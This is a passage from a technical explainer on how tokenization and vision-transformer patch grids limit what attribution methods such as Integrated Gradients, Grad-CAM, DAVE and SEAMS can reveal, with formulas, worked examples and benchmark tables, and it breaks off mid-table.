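# How tokenization and patch size limit what attribution methods can show

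## What an attribution score is attached to

Attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input an attribution score, a number for how much that part contributed. If a classifier labels a photograph "fireboat", an attribution method can map the pixels or regions that led to the label. If a language model is given a question, the method scores each piece of the question. Developers use the scores to find faults in a model, and a doctor might use them to see which part of a scan led to a model's diagnosis.

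*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution for a network $F$, an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ and a baseline input $x'$ that represents the absence of any signal, such as a black image. An attribution is a vector $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction $F(x)$. The definition takes the parts $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ as given. For transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many image models, these parts usually come from a preprocessing step that cuts text into tokens and images into patches.

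### Tokens, patches and embeddings

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of strings called tokens, and a program called a tokenizer converts every text into a sequence of them. A vocabulary of whole words would fail on rare names and new compounds. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, avoided this problem by adapting byte pair encoding, a compression algorithm. It starts from single characters, counts every neighbouring pair of symbols in a training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The number of merges is the only setting. On a toy dictionary of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", the first merges produce a word-final "r", then "lo", "low" and a word-final "er". The tokenizer then splits "lower", which is not in the dictionary, into "low" and "er".

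That cut happens to fall on a grammatical boundary, but the algorithm only counts frequencies, and Sennrich and colleagues note that some of their splits leave pieces that nobody could translate independently. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) gives the example of an unfinished sentence, "My grandpa went to Himalayas and saw a". Its eight words become ten tokens because "grandpa" is split into "grand" and "pa", and "Himalayas" into "Himal" and "ayas".

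The model replaces each token with an embedding, a vector learned in training and stored in a table. With many tokenizers, "grand" has the same embedding whether it begins "grandpa" or is a separate word, as in "a grand hotel". The vectors for the two uses can differ only in later layers, which combine information from neighbouring tokens.

Images go through a similar step. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the vision transformer, which treats square blocks of pixels the way a language model treats tokens. An image of $H$ by $W$ pixels with patches of $P$ by $P$ pixels gives

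$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

patches. At 224 by 224 pixels and a patch size of 16, that is a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The model lays them out in a row and multiplies them by a learned matrix, the same one for every patch, to get the patch embedding. It then adds a vector for the patch's position. One further learned vector goes in front of the sequence, and its final state supplies the classification.

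The choice of patch size depends mainly on compute, because smaller patches give the model more items to process. A 224 × 224 image makes 49 patches if each is 32 pixels wide, and 256 if each is 14 pixels wide. The grid is the same whatever the image shows, so a patch boundary can run through an eye. A patch embedding is a linear function of the pixel values, so gradients can be computed for single pixels, but not for the letters in a text token.

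### How the methods compute a score

The simplest method is gradient times input. In a linear model, an analyst can multiply each coefficient by the value of its feature. In a deep network, the gradient replaces the coefficient, so the score is $x_i \cdot \partial F / \partial x_i$. The method fails where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-variable network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Going from $x = 0$ to $x = 2$ raises the output from 0 to 1, but the curve is flat beyond $x = 1$, so at $x = 2$ the gradient and the score are both zero.

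Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, accumulates gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. For text, the usual baseline is a sequence of all-zero embeddings. No real text matches this baseline, but unimportant words tend to get small embeddings in training, so zero is a reasonable way to represent the absence of information. In the formula, $x_i is a single number, such as one coordinate of an embedding. To score a token, the analyst sums the scores of all the coordinates of its embedding.

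Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, write the share of feature $i$ as

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, minus its output when none are. The bracketed term is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to $S$, and the formula averages that change over all the orders in which the features could be added. These scores are also complete (game theorists say "efficient"). Computing them exactly takes $2^d$ evaluations, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible above about 20 features. A vision transformer with 196 patches far exceeds that, so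 analysts sample subsets or treat several patches as one feature.

Two complete methods can divide the same total differently. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), the total is 1. Integrated Gradients assigns all of it to $x_1$, which is the smaller variable along the whole path, while Shapley values assign one half to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". The division also depends on the baseline. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly from a baseline of (0, 0) but assigns it all to $x_2$ from a baseline of (1, 0). With the zero baseline, neither factor has any effect without the other. An effect that appears only when several units are present together is called an interaction, and a list with one score per unit has no entry for it.

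Removal methods delete parts of the input and measure how the output changes, without using gradients. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best known of these methods, LIME. LIME removes random sets of parts, records the model's output for each altered input, and fits a linear model $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ to the results, where $z'$ has a 1 for each part still present and a 0 for each part removed. Altered inputs that are closer to the original count more in the fit. The weights $w$ are the attribution scores. The parts are words in text and superpixels in images. Superpixels are contiguous regions of similar pixels, which LIME removes by greying them out.

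Relevance propagation works backwards from the output. In the version that Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, describe, a neuron $j$ with relevance $R_j$ passes it down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ times the weight of its connection to $j$. In practice a small constant in the denominator keeps the division stable. Without it, each layer passes on exactly as much relevance as it received, and the scores of the pixels sum to the model's output.

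Attention-based methods use weights that a transformer already computes. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average over vectors from all positions. Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, give the operation as $\mathrm{Softmax}(QK^\top / \sqrt{d})\,V$, where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are linear transformations of the position vectors and $d$ here is their length. The softmax part contains the weights, which should be read as scores for the tokens or patches only with caution. Sundararajan and colleagues point out, for a recurrent network with attention, that attention is only one of several routes from an input token to the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, add that the network mixes its inputs before it weighs them. The weight on a position therefore applies to everything in that position's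 vector, which may include a good deal from other tokens.

### Tests of an explanation

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model relied on. DeYoung and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is agreement with the evidence people would mark, and propose two measures of faithfulness. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$ on input $x$, and let $r$ be the part of $x$ that the explanation picks out.

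$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Suppose a model rates a review as positive with probability 0.90. If removing the highlighted words lowers the probability to 0.30, comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.60. If the highlighted words alone give 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. When an explanation gives tokens graded scores, the benchmark computes both measures for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and averages the results for each measure.

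In the benchmark's results, one method can be more plausible than another but less faithful. On movie reviews, attention weights agreed with human annotations better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of ranking quality), but LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.187, against 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random scores).

The equivalent test for images is pixel deletion, also known as pixel flipping. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes ranking the pixels by score and then replacing them one at a time with zeros or random values, starting with the highest. A steep early fall in the model's output counts as evidence for the explanation. Samek and colleagues extended the idea from pixels to regions. They overwrote squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, up to 100 squares or 15.7 per cent of the image, and found that relevance propagation beat two older methods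 on three datasets. The square, which is the unit of their test, need not match the unit of the explanation or of the model. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more general worry that deletion may lower the output merely because the damaged image looks like nothing in the training data.

The pointing game, as used by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, checks whether the highest point of a heatmap lies on a human-annotated object of the class in question. This measures localization, and a faithful map can fail it. In one of the paper's examples, the map for the tag "father" mostly highlights the child in the picture, and Zhang and colleagues infer that the classifier's father prediction may depend heavily on a child being present. A pointing game with fathers as the target would count that map as a miss.

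### Three kinds of unit

Discussions of attribution methods often use "feature" for several things at once. The input unit is the piece that the model processes as one item, either a token or a patch. The scored unit is the piece that the explanation assigns a number to. The unit of meaning is the piece that a person looking at the explanation sees as meaningful on its own, such as a word, a name, an ear or a wheel.

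Sometimes the model, the explanation and the reader all use the same unit. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, with single words as its input. It reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out posts. LIME, which also scores words, gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, 99 per cent of them in the atheism class. Because the input and the scores were both in words, a reader could take the high score for "Posting" to mean that the classifier relied on that word.

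In the sentence about the Himalayas, "went" is a whole word and a single token with one score. "Himal" is also a single token with one score, but it is only part of a word, and English readers don't use it as a unit. Amara and colleagues suggest giving both pieces of that word their average score, or treating them as a single player in the Shapley calculation. Either way, the score then applies to the whole word, although the model still reads two tokens.

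The units a model reads, the units an attribution method scores, and the feature a person would name as the reason can all differ at once. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", and concede that the presence or absence of superpixels could not explain it. If this model were a vision transformer, it would read square patches, while LIME would score irregular superpixels. A person would name the brownish tint of the whole photograph, which belongs to no particular patch or superpixel.

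The analyst partly chooses which units are scored. A gradient method can score the pixels inside a patch, and a removal method can grey out regions much larger than a patch. LIME scores superpixels, which are regions found by a segmentation algorithm, Quick-Shift by default. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) describes this segmentation step as crucial to the explanation, because LIME measures relevance by altering only those regions.

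### How a correct score can mislead

These distinctions lead to an argument about what attribution scores can tell anyone. It has three premises.

1. A score belongs to a unit.
2. Readers take the score as a statement about the content of that unit.
3. The features that a model uses often do not match the units.

If all of this holds, a score can be correct by the method's own definition and still leave the reader with a false belief about the model.

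Attribution scores belong to units because an attribution is defined as having exactly one entry per $x_i$. Sarpong and Commey argue that every method rests on hidden choices, and they organize the field around five of them: how to represent a missing feature, which baseline to use, which path to follow, which perturbations to sample, and what quantity to conserve. All five presuppose a list of features numbered from 1 to $d$, which someone has to draw up first.

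Researchers, like other readers, go from "these pixels have high scores" to "the network uses what these pixels show", an inference so natural that it is easy to miss. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The rims of the lesions received positive scores and their interiors negative ones, and from this the paper concludes that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion.

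Features and units can fail to match in several ways. A feature may be smaller than its unit, like a plural ending inside a token. It may also span several units. In a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, Sundararajan and colleagues found that "how many" signals a number, though neither word does so alone. A feature may also be the absence of something. Samek and colleagues show a heatmap for a handwritten 3 in which part of the evidence is the missing stroke on the left that would have made the digit an 8. The score for that evidence falls on blank background. They warn that a heatmap "is not a segmentation mask" and that the evidence for a class need not have a location.

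*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) documents a closely related misreading. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes input for the next. Nguyen ran Integrated Gradients on a model's answers to 120 questions and let every earlier token receive a score. The model's own previous output received 29 per cent of the total and the question only 25 per cent. These figures correctly describe how the model predicted its next token, but someone who wants to know what in the prompt led to the answer could easily conclude from them that the question hardly mattered. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. If a summary contained an invented fact, this misreading would lead a developer to examine how the model generates text instead of a passage in the source document.

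## How patches limit the detail of image explanations

A vision transformer that splits a 224×224-pixel image into 16×16-pixel patches has 196 input units, and many explanations of its output consist of 196 numbers, one for each patch. Others consist of 50,176, one for each pixel. Papers usually print both as coloured overlays of the same size, so readers can't tell from the picture alone how fine the explanation is.

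### Patch scores enlarged to the size of the image

Grad-CAM is the best-known coarse method. Its inventors wrote it for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and record each filter's response at every position in a feature map. For feature maps $A^k$ with $h$ by $w$ positions and a class score $y$, the method computes

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{hw}\sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{uv}} \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

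The weight $\alpha_k$ is the average effect that raising feature map $k$ has on the class score, and $L$ is a heatmap with $h$ by $w$ values.

A vision transformer has no such feature maps. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers adapt the method. They take the vectors from a layer, drop the one used for classification, and treat each coordinate of the remaining patch vectors as a feature map. The method then gives one score per patch. They arrange the 196 scores in a 14 by 14 grid, enlarge the grid to the size of the image, and rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

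The patch scores are often enlarged by bilinear interpolation. Take two neighbouring patches with scores of 0.2 and 0.8, whose centres are 16 pixels apart. A pixel on the line between the centres, 4 pixels from the first, gets 0.2 + (4/16) × 0.6 = 0.35. The calculation doesn't use the pixel's own colour. Every value in the enlarged map is a weighted average of at most four patch scores, so the map is smooth but adds no information to the 196 scores. Its highest point always falls at the centre of a patch, even if the evidence is a bird's eye in that patch's top left corner.

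Some transformers merge patches as they process an image and end with an even coarser grid. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) found square blocks in the Grad-CAM maps of three such models, where a 7 by 7 grid had to be enlarged by a factor of 32.

The name "Grad-CAM" can also refer to many different sets of 196 numbers. Wall and colleagues list six places in each transformer layer where an analyst could take the patch data, and two ways of averaging the gradients. Over the twelve layers of ViT-B/16, the standard mid-sized model with 16-pixel patches, that makes 144 possible maps, not counting plain attention weights. For a single photograph of a terrier, some of these maps concentrate on the dog, others highlight its surroundings, and a few look almost inverted. Maps from the last layer can be nearly blank because the classifier reads only the extra classification vector there. Changing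 the final patch vectors doesn't affect the class score, so their gradients are zero.

Wall and colleagues read 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a closely related method to vision transformers. Only 26 justified their adaptation or explicitly cited one, and those 26 used 13 distinct methods. Another 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. If a paper doesn't report the layer and the weighting, readers can't check whether the researchers picked the most convincing map, knowingly or not. Vectors in deeper layers also hold more information from other patches, so the choice of layer changes what a patch score refers to.

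### The gradient inside a patch

Gradient methods can go below the patch, because the embedding is linear. Write the colour values of one patch as a list $x$ and the embedding matrix as $E$. The patch enters the model as $z = Ex$ plus a constant, and the rest of the model has no other access to those pixels. If $g$ is the gradient of the output $F$ with respect to $z$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x} = E^\top g = \sum_k g_k\, e_k$$

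where $e_k$ is the $k$-th row of $E$. Each row has one entry for every colour value in the patch, so it can be drawn as a small 16 by 16 picture, and such a row is usually called a filter. The gradient map inside every patch is therefore a weighted sum of the same filters. The weights $g$ differ between patches and depend on the whole image, but the filters never change.

Suppose a patch has two pixels and the embedding has two filters, (1, 1) for total brightness and (1, −1) for contrast. If the model responds only to brightness in this patch, then $g = (1, 0)$ and the pixel gradient is (1, 1), which is the same for both pixels. If it responds only to contrast, the gradient is (1, −1). If it responds equally to brightness and contrast, the gradient is (2, 0), so all the attribution goes to the left pixel.

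The formula also explains the grid texture that appears in many pixel-level maps of vision transformers. Let $\bar g$ be the average of $g$ over all patches. The gradient in patch $p$ then splits into two parts:

$$E^\top g_p = E^\top \bar g + E^\top (g_p - \bar g)$$

The filters are identical in all 196 patches, so they repeat every 16 pixels. Each patch has its own weights for them, so nothing makes the gradient match across a border, and a seam appears there. If the filters have small values near their edges, the gradient will also be faint along every patch border, whatever the image shows.

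### What the embedding can lose

How much detail reaches the model depends on whether the embedding has room for it.

| Model and patch size | Colour values per patch | Numbers in the embedding | Directions of pixel change that must be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 16 pixels | 768 | 768 | 0 |
| ViT-B, 32 pixels | 3,072 | 768 | 2,304 |
| ViT-L, 14 pixels | 588 | 1,024 | 0 |

The last column is a minimum, since a trained matrix may discard more. *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (2024) derives this minimum from the rank-nullity theorem of linear algebra. When a patch has more colour values than its embedding has numbers, some changes to the pixels leave the embedding, and therefore the output, exactly as it was. The same noise pattern can be added to any image without changing the output. In a 224-pixel image with 32-pixel patches, at least 112,896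 of the 150,528 independent directions of change, or three quarters, have no effect on the output.

The plain gradient handles this correctly, because $E^\top g$ has no component in an invisible direction. Gradient times input doesn't, as the two-pixel example shows if we keep only the brightness filter and give it a weight of 1. The model can't tell the patch (3, 1) from the patch (2, 2), since both total 4, but gradient times input scores the pixels 3 and 1 in the first case and 2 and 2 in the second. The patch total is right both times, but the split within the patch comes from image differences that the model can't detect. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline has the same problem. With 32-pixel patches, part of the sharpness in a sharp-looking map may therefore come from contrast that the model never received.

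In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trace a prediction back to the regions of the training images that influenced it. They compared two convolutional networks with ViT-B/16 and saw that the transformer's maps formed a patchwork, often looking uniform within each patch. They conclude that patch size limits the effective resolution of a gradient map, because the gradient passes through the patch embedding and is computed separately in each patch.

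As an observation about those maps this is probably right, but it doesn't follow from the architecture. With 768 independent filters for 768 colour values, some choice of weights produces any pattern at all inside a 16-pixel patch. Separate calculation explains seams between patches, not flatness within them. The flatness needs another cause. The model may mostly use its smoother filters, or fine detail may have cancelled when Bacha and George averaged the maps of 20 noisy copies of each image. (Their score compares gradients of the model's parameters, which can add a further term to the formula, but that term doesn't force a flat patch either.)

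There is also evidence that models keep detail from inside a patch. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) used probes, small models trained to extract information from another model's internal vectors, to recover the cells of a grid from frozen vision encoders with 16-pixel patches. The probes were more accurate for cells inside one patch than for cells split by a patch border. So a method that gives one score per patch can miss distinctions that the encoder preserves.

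Attribution maps can show detail inside a patch, but readers can mistake the embedding's filters for content in the photograph. If the model relies on a filter with a diagonal stripe, the gradient shows a diagonal stripe even when the patch contains only sky. The stripe correctly shows which pixel changes would alter the output most.

### DAVE: averaging the grid away

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a three-step method that keeps pixel scores and suppresses the grid.

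The first changes the gradient. Wróbel and colleagues write each layer as $F(X) = L(X)X + B$, a linear map $L(X)$ that itself depends on the input, plus a constant. In an attention layer, for example, $L(X)$ contains the attention weights. The product rule gives a derivative with two terms:

$$D_XF = L(X) + \big(D_XL(X)(\cdot)\big)X$$

The first term is what the layer does to this input. The second, called operator variation, is how the layer's behaviour would change if the input moved slightly. DAVE drops the second term because it can amplify tiny disturbances. For the activation function $x\,\sigma(x)$ at $x = 2$, with $\sigma$ the logistic function, the first term is 0.88 and the second is 0.21, so the full derivative is 1.09. DAVE keeps only 0.88 and multiplies it by the input to get 1.76, which is exactly the function's value, whereas gradient times input gives 2.18. To drop the second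 term, DAVE runs the model forward as usual and treats attention weights and similar quantities as constants in the backward pass.

The backward pass still ends with $E^\top$, so the grid remains. In the second step, DAVE randomly flips the image, rotates it by up to 20 degrees and shifts it by up to a tenth of its width. It computes a map for each altered copy, undoes the alteration on the map, and averages the results. The patch grid stays fixed while the picture moves, so undoing the movement puts the grid texture in a different place each time. Averaging largely cancels this texture but keeps patterns that follow the object, because they line up. A tenth of 224 pixels is about 22, more than one patch width, so the shifts can put the grid in every position relative to the object.

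The third step adds random noise to each copy before the calculation, which smooths out scores that are unstable under small changes. For ordinary models, this noise can be large. At the strongest setting, the model receives the image at half strength with noise added at 0.87 of full strength. DAVE averages over 50 copies and multiplies the result by the original pixels.

Wróbel and colleagues tested localization with two metrics. GridPG puts four images of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid and measures the share of positive attribution that falls on the image of the target class. EnergyPG measures the share that falls inside a human-drawn box around the object. The two tables below include SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation with special rules for attention. They also include LeGrad and Chefer-LRP, which combine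 attention weights with gradients to score whole patches. Wróbel and colleagues enlarged the maps from these last two methods by bilinear interpolation. All four models use 16-pixel patches, and all figures are percentages.

| GridPG | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 32.67 | 30.25 | 30.01 | 33.28 |
| Integrated Gradients | 39.86 | 36.11 | 31.68 | 36.98 |
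| SmoothGrad | 34.27 | 30.18 | 31.48 | 33.13 |
| LeGrad | 47.71 | 42.58 | 34.62 | 28.96 |
| AttnLRP | 58.40 | 54.63 | 53.84 | 37.49 |
| Chefer-LRP | 54.98 | 55.47 | 52.27 | 49.99 |
| DAVE | 60.19 | 63.52 | 65.76 | 51.33 |

| EnergyPG | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 55.33 | 62.72 | 67.32 | 69.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 58.51 | 64.22 | 68.12 | 72.15 |
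| SmoothGrad | 56.02 | 60.78 | 68.10 | 70.93 |
| LeGrad | 80.06 | 77.83 | 77.54 | 82.26 |
| AttnLRP | 60.75 | 68.16 | 77.65 | 75.98 |
| Chefer-LRP | 80.82 | 79.62 | 81.94 | 81.56 |
| DAVE | 78.60 | 82.23 | 82.43 | 83.38 |

DAVE comes first in seven of the eight columns. The exception is EnergyPG on ViT-B/16, where both patch-level methods beat it. Chefer-LRP scores 80.82 there, compared with 78.60 for DAVE. On DeiT-III-B, DAVE leads Chefer-LRP by only half a point.

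These results are good evidence that DAVE puts attribution on the right object. They provide little evidence about detail inside a patch, because neither measure requires any. In a 2 by 2 grid, the borders between images coincide with patch borders, so a map that gives every pixel in a patch the same score could reach 100 per cent on GridPG. A more direct test would be to delete the higher-scoring half of the pixels in every patch and compare the effect with deleting the lower-scoring half.

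A second comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the patch embedding. B-cos networks replace ordinary linear layers with ones whose weights align with the input, so that the network's weights serve as an explanation. Wróbel and colleagues compared a B-cos transformer that uses the usual patch embedding with one that uses a convolutional stem, which first processes the pixels through a few layers of small sliding filters.

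| Explanation | GridPG: no stem | GridPG: with stem | EnergyPG: no stem | EnergyPG: with stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, built in | 79.67 | 87.66 | 69.41 | 75.61 |
| DAVE | 84.00 | 88.43 | 78.55 | 79.63 |

DAVE raises EnergyPG by 9.14 points without the stem and by 4.02 with it. On GridPG, the gain falls from 4.33 points without the stem to 0.77 with it. We would expect smaller gains with the stem if much of the noise that DAVE removes comes from cutting the image into patches. However, the two models differ in more than their explanations, so the comparison can't confirm this.

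### What the averaging removes

Wróbel and colleagues say that the grid patterns DAVE removes contribute to the model's behaviour. They remove them because the patterns are much the same for every image, and so don't help to explain why a particular image got its label.

That argument is reasonable for the part of the texture that is constant, but weaker for the effects of grid position, which differ from image to image. According to *Can't Find Waldo* (2026), moving the patch grid by a few pixels changes which features it splits, and a model's performance can vary as a result. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats the same dependence as a fault in predictions that cover every part of an image, and uses the average of the predictions over several grid positions as the system's output. DAVE averages only the explanation, and the model still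 predicts from a single grid position.

Suppose a model recognizes a small bird only when a patch border misses its beak. An average over shifts helps show what in the scene supports "bird", but it hides why the model failed on one particular photograph. In defense of averaging, Wróbel and colleagues can point to their check on 6,000 images, where predictions usually changed little for rotations within 20 degrees. However, they summarize that check with a median, and the failures that people most want to explain may be far from it.

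DAVE's first step also ignores how one patch affects the model's attention to another. For an output of the form $a(x_1)\,x_2$, where $x_1$ determines how strongly the model attends to $x_2$, DAVE treats $a$ as a constant, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. If a collar in one patch makes the model attend to a dog's face in another, the collar gets no credit for that effect.

DAVE seems to recover evidence that stays stable when the image is shifted, but to discard some of what the model did with the original image. Its maps are therefore better for finding what in a scene supports a label than for finding the cause of a single odd result.

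### Searching for pixels that are enough

SEAMS, from July 2026, starts from a different question: which pixels would be enough to keep the output as it is? Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, give every pixel an adjustable number, make the numbers positive, and turn them into a mask

$$M = \mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha\, u / \mathrm{mean}(u),\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

where $u$ holds the positive numbers and $\alpha$ is a budget for how much of the image may stay visible. Where $M$ is 1 the original pixel stays. Elsewhere the method fills in a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same image. It then adjusts the mask over hundreds or thousands of steps so that the model's output stays close to the original while $\alpha$ shrinks. The gradients that steer the search still pass through $E^\top$, but they only propose changes to the mask. The mask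 has to preserve the output when the model actually reads the altered image.

Trędowicz and colleagues compared SEAMS with DAVE and older methods on ViT-B/16. One test keeps the top-scoring 10 per cent of pixels, fills in the rest from their surroundings, and records the probability of the target class. Another gradually removes pixels, starting with the top-scoring ones, and averages that probability over the course of the removal.

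| Method | Scored unit | Keep top 10% (higher is better) | Remove top pixels first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | pixel | 74.2 | 39.7 |
| DAVE | pixel | 56.4 | 64.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | pixel | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Gradient times input | pixel | 27.5 | 55.1 |
| Chefer-LRP | patch | 30.8 | 23.2 |
| LeGrad | patch | 26.0 | 23.2 |

The two tests rank the methods in nearly opposite order. SEAMS and DAVE do best when the test keeps pixels, and the patch-level methods do best when it removes them. One likely reason is that the tests fill in the missing pixels. A few scattered pixels are enough to roughly reconstruct the whole image, and removing them does little damage because their neighbours remain. A solid block is harder to restore, so removing it does more damage.

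A control experiment by Trędowicz and colleagues supports this reading. On the smaller ViT-S/16, keeping a random scatter of 10 per cent of the pixels preserved a class probability of 51.6 per cent, compared with 58.8 per cent for SEAMS, 28.3 per cent for Integrated Gradients and 13.5 per cent for a solid box in the centre of the image. A large part of SEAMS's advantage over patch-level maps on this test may therefore come from the shape of its map rather than from identifying the important pixels more accurately.

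The masks also depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. Over ten images, the class probability averaged 0.93 when the hidden area was blurred and 0.68 when it was plain grey. For an image of a spaniel, it was 0.93 and 0.34. The selected pixels are enough to keep the probability high only together with the blurred shapes around them. They also may not include everything the model used. In a picture of many strawberries, SEAMS tends to mark one or a few, while DAVE marks them all. In the setting used for the table, SEAMS took 49 seconds per image and DAVE took about one.

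### Certified pixels

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, leave the attribution method alone and ask which of its pixel scores are stable. They mark the top $K$ per cent of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant, add random noise to the image 100 times, and repeat the attribution each time. If a pixel gets the same mark with a probability above a threshold $\tau$, they certify it. Otherwise they abstain. The certificate guarantees, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that the pixel's smoothed mark will not change for any alteration of the image smaller than

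$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With their settings of $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, $R$ is 0.10. That allows a change of 0.10 in one colour value, or of about 0.00026 in all 150,528 of them at once. Moving a photograph sideways by a single pixel normally changes it by far more, so the certificate gives no protection against a different position of the patch grid.

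A certified score can still be wrong, because a pattern that never changes is easy to certify. Anani and colleagues found this in ResNet-18, a convolutional network, where two gradient methods applied to the last layer produced an almost constant grid artifact. Those maps had very high certification rates but located the target class no better than chance.

On ViT-B/16, pixel-level gradient maps received few certificates. RISE was the most reliable method. It hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes. RISE draws its masks on a 6 by 6 grid and enlarges them by interpolation. On a 224-pixel image, each cell is about 37 pixels wide, more than twice the width of a 16-pixel patch.

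## What happens when the image is divided differently

A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and an explanation method may divide the same image differently. Researchers have varied both divisions. If they change the model's patches, they have to train another model, and any difference in the explanations may come from its new weights. They can keep the same model if they change only the regions that receive scores.

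### Transformers trained on squares, random cells and superpixels

In *A Spitting Image*, Aasan, Kolbjørnsen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using three ways of dividing the image. One model took the usual square patches as input. Another, called SPiT, used superpixels. Its tokenizer starts from single pixels, joins each one to its most similar neighbour, and repeats this with the resulting regions. After four rounds, a 224×224-pixel image has 197 regions on average, almost the same as the 196 patches of the usual grid.

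A third model, the control, took Voronoi cells as input. These are made by scattering points at random and assigning each pixel to the nearest point. The cells are irregular, like superpixels, but their boundaries don't depend on the image's content. If irregular shapes alone made explanations more faithful, Voronoi cells should help too.

To feed an irregular region to a transformer, the tokenizer resizes the box around it to a small, fixed-size square, blanks out pixels from other regions, and adds a description of the region's position and shape. If the square is 16 pixels wide, a region 64 pixels wide shrinks to a quarter of its width. The region's outline can therefore follow an object to the pixel while detail inside it is lost.

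A model's weights suit the way images were divided during its training. With extra texture information in the input, the three models reached similar ImageNet accuracies of 0.81 for squares, 0.79 for random cells and 0.80 for superpixels. But the square-patch model's accuracy fell by 0.49 when it received random cells and by 0.80 when it received superpixels.

Aasan and colleagues took two kinds of attribution map from each model. Attention flow multiplies the attention weights of all layers:

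$$A_{\text{flow}} = \prod_{i=1}^{\ell} \big((1-\lambda)I + \lambda A_i\big)$$

Here $A_i$ holds the attention weights of layer $i$, the identity matrix $I$ stands for the part of each vector that bypasses attention, and $\lambda$ is 0.9. Suppose the classification vector gives patch A a weight of 0.5 in the last layer, and A gives patch B a weight of 0.4 in the previous layer. This route adds 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 ≈ 0.16 to B's score.

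The other kind of map uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. For each class, the researchers computed five typical classification vectors. They combined the predicted class's five vectors with the image's token vectors and found the main direction of variation. Each token's score is its position along that direction.

For comparison, they ran LIME on all three models with the same regions and random masks. The regions came from SLIC, which clusters pixels by colour and position, with a target of about 64 regions per image. The table gives the results on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the deletion measures of DeYoung and colleagues. The 95 per cent confidence intervals extend at most 0.007 to either side.

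| | Square patches | Random cells | Superpixels |
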